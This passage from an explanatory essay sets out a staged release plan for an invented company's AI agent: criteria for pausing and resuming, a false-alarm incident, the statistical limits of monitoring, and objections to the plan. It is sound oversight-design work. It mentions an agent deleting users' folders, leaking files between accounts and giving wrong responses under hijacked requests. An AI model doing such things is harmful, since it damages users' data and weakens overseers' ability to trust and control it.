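After repairing the fault, engineers plant files in the temporary folders and force 30,000 restarts. None of the files reaches another account. By the rule of three, the fault now affects fewer than 1 restart in 10,000, or 1 session in 10 million. Gathering the same evidence from ordinary use would take 30 million sessions, or 60 days of full release.

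The volunteers get the agent back on day 26 and the 5% group on day 29. The repair does not affect how the agent deletes files, so the 50,000 sessions from days 18 and 19 still count toward the deletion test. The decision on full release moves from day 30 to day 38.

### An incident that turns out to be a false alarm

In another run of the same plan, two volunteers report missing folders on the afternoon of day 10. Only 9,000 sessions are a week old, so two apparent cases are enough to cross the growth limit. The preview continues, but the agent must now ask before every deletion.

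The next morning, two reviewers from outside the product team go through the logs. One volunteer had asked the agent to clear out old exports and had approved a list that included the folder. In the other case, the agent had deleted nothing, and the volunteer's cloud storage program had removed the folder 40 minutes after the session ended.

The reviewers remove both cases from the count, and the extra confirmations end after 22 hours. If one session in ten involves a deletion, the false alarm inconveniences people in fewer than 300 sessions. The first enlargement can still happen after day 17.

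If even one case had been upheld, the expansion would have been delayed by nine days. This gave the product team a strong reason to explain both cases away, so that team doesn't decide whether they count. The company records the false alarm but leaves the limit unchanged for now, because a team that adjusts a limit on the day it is crossed will usually loosen it. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating at set intervals and after major changes, and recording each decision.

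### What should permit resumption

The strongest evidence for resuming is that engineers can reproduce the fault and that it stops when they apply the repair. How many times they need to test the repair depends on how often the fault appeared before. If it occurred in one attempt in five, 14 clean attempts in a row would happen by luck 4% of the time even if the repair did nothing. If it occurred in one attempt in 100, the engineers need about 300 clean attempts for similar confidence.

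The board of the invented company also requires the following:

- The monitor catches the fault when staff plant it.
- Engineers have searched for the same mistake elsewhere in the product.
- The company has told the people affected and repaired what it can.
- Someone who did not build the repair has checked the evidence.
- Access returns in stages, beginning with the volunteers.

If nobody finds the cause, the company can bring the agent back without the suspected feature, but it shouldn't restore that feature just because a week has passed without a recurrence. A fault that appeared once in 100,000 sessions probably wouldn't reappear in a week of use by the volunteers, even if it was still there.

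Drug trials offer a model for the decision. O'Brien and colleagues describe how vaccine makers paused COVID-19 trials when a participant fell ill. An independent safety board investigated and could recommend restarting the trial, keeping it stopped, or restarting slowly with more tests. Regulators then reviewed the recommendation. This process can be slow. AstraZeneca, for example, needed approval in five countries to continue one trial. A similar review would be excessive for a lost folder, but after a leak between accounts the company could reasonably ask an outside security firm to confirm the fix.

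### Objections to the plan

A team can game fixed thresholds by reclassifying a harmful session as a misunderstanding or by making the monitor less sensitive. The planted sessions and outside reviewers make both harder, though not impossible. A subtler danger is that people stop worrying because every signal is below its limit. In April 2025, OpenAI's numbers looked good, but the testers who felt uneasy were right. The plan's thresholds can therefore hold a release back, but meeting them never obliges the board to go ahead.

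AWS warns that fixed limits also miss gradual change. If undo requests rose by 2% a day, they would take three weeks to exceed the baseline by 50%. AWS recommends a baseline that keeps updating, with a weekly window for agents that are still changing. But at 2% a day, each week's figure would be only about 15% above the last, and the baseline would rise with the problem. AWS also suggests collecting two to four weeks of data to set a baseline, which would take up much of the thirty days. The company therefore keeps its week-one figures as a fixed reference and has someone check the trend every week.

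Stricter limits would catch more problems but also raise more false alarms. If each of the eight signals had a 3% chance of a false alarm every week, the chance of at least one in four weeks would be 62%. A company can tolerate that if most alarms only delay new users, but not if every alarm shuts the agent down.

The second objection is that a pause harms people who rely on the agent. O'Brien and colleagues note that a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries, and they expect companies to become less willing to withdraw a model as more products depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to need either. This low early reliance is a good argument for strict stop events in the first weeks, when a pause interrupts 1,000 volunteers or a group that has had the agent for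 a few days.

Later on, customers need a fallback, such as an earlier version or a way to finish the job by hand. O'Brien and colleagues suggest agreeing on fallbacks in advance and making sure that guarantees of uninterrupted service don't pressure a provider to restore a dangerous model. They would also let safety-critical customers keep access during some restrictions, but this makes sense only if the fault can't affect those customers. In the paper's case of the hijacked requests, exempted customers kept receiving wrong responses about 15% of the time.

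A provider that pauses may also lose customers to a less careful competitor. O'Brien and colleagues propose shared standards and incentives but leave the problem largely open, and one company's plan can't solve it.

The objection that thirty days is too short is mostly correct. If a release to 5% of users runs for T days without a detected harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 60/T harmful sessions a day at full release, however many sessions people run. That limit is 12 a day after five days and would take 60 days to fall to one a day, even with a perfect monitor.

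Some harms take even longer to appear. A flaw in code that the agent wrote may go unnoticed until someone attacks it, and a problem in an archive may go unnoticed if an accountant opens it only once a year. The company launches near the tenth of the month so that month-end work falls within the 5% stage, but a thirty-day plan can't also cover year-end work.

The company continues some of the monitoring after full release. It keeps a random 1% of subscribers without the agent for another 60 days as a control group, and it stores logs and recoverable copies of deleted files for 90 days. On day 60, staff contact 200 early users and check what became of the agent's work, including whether its code has security flaws. This monitoring would not reveal harms spread thinly across society, such as people gradually losing a skill. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that restricting a model is the right response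 to such harms.
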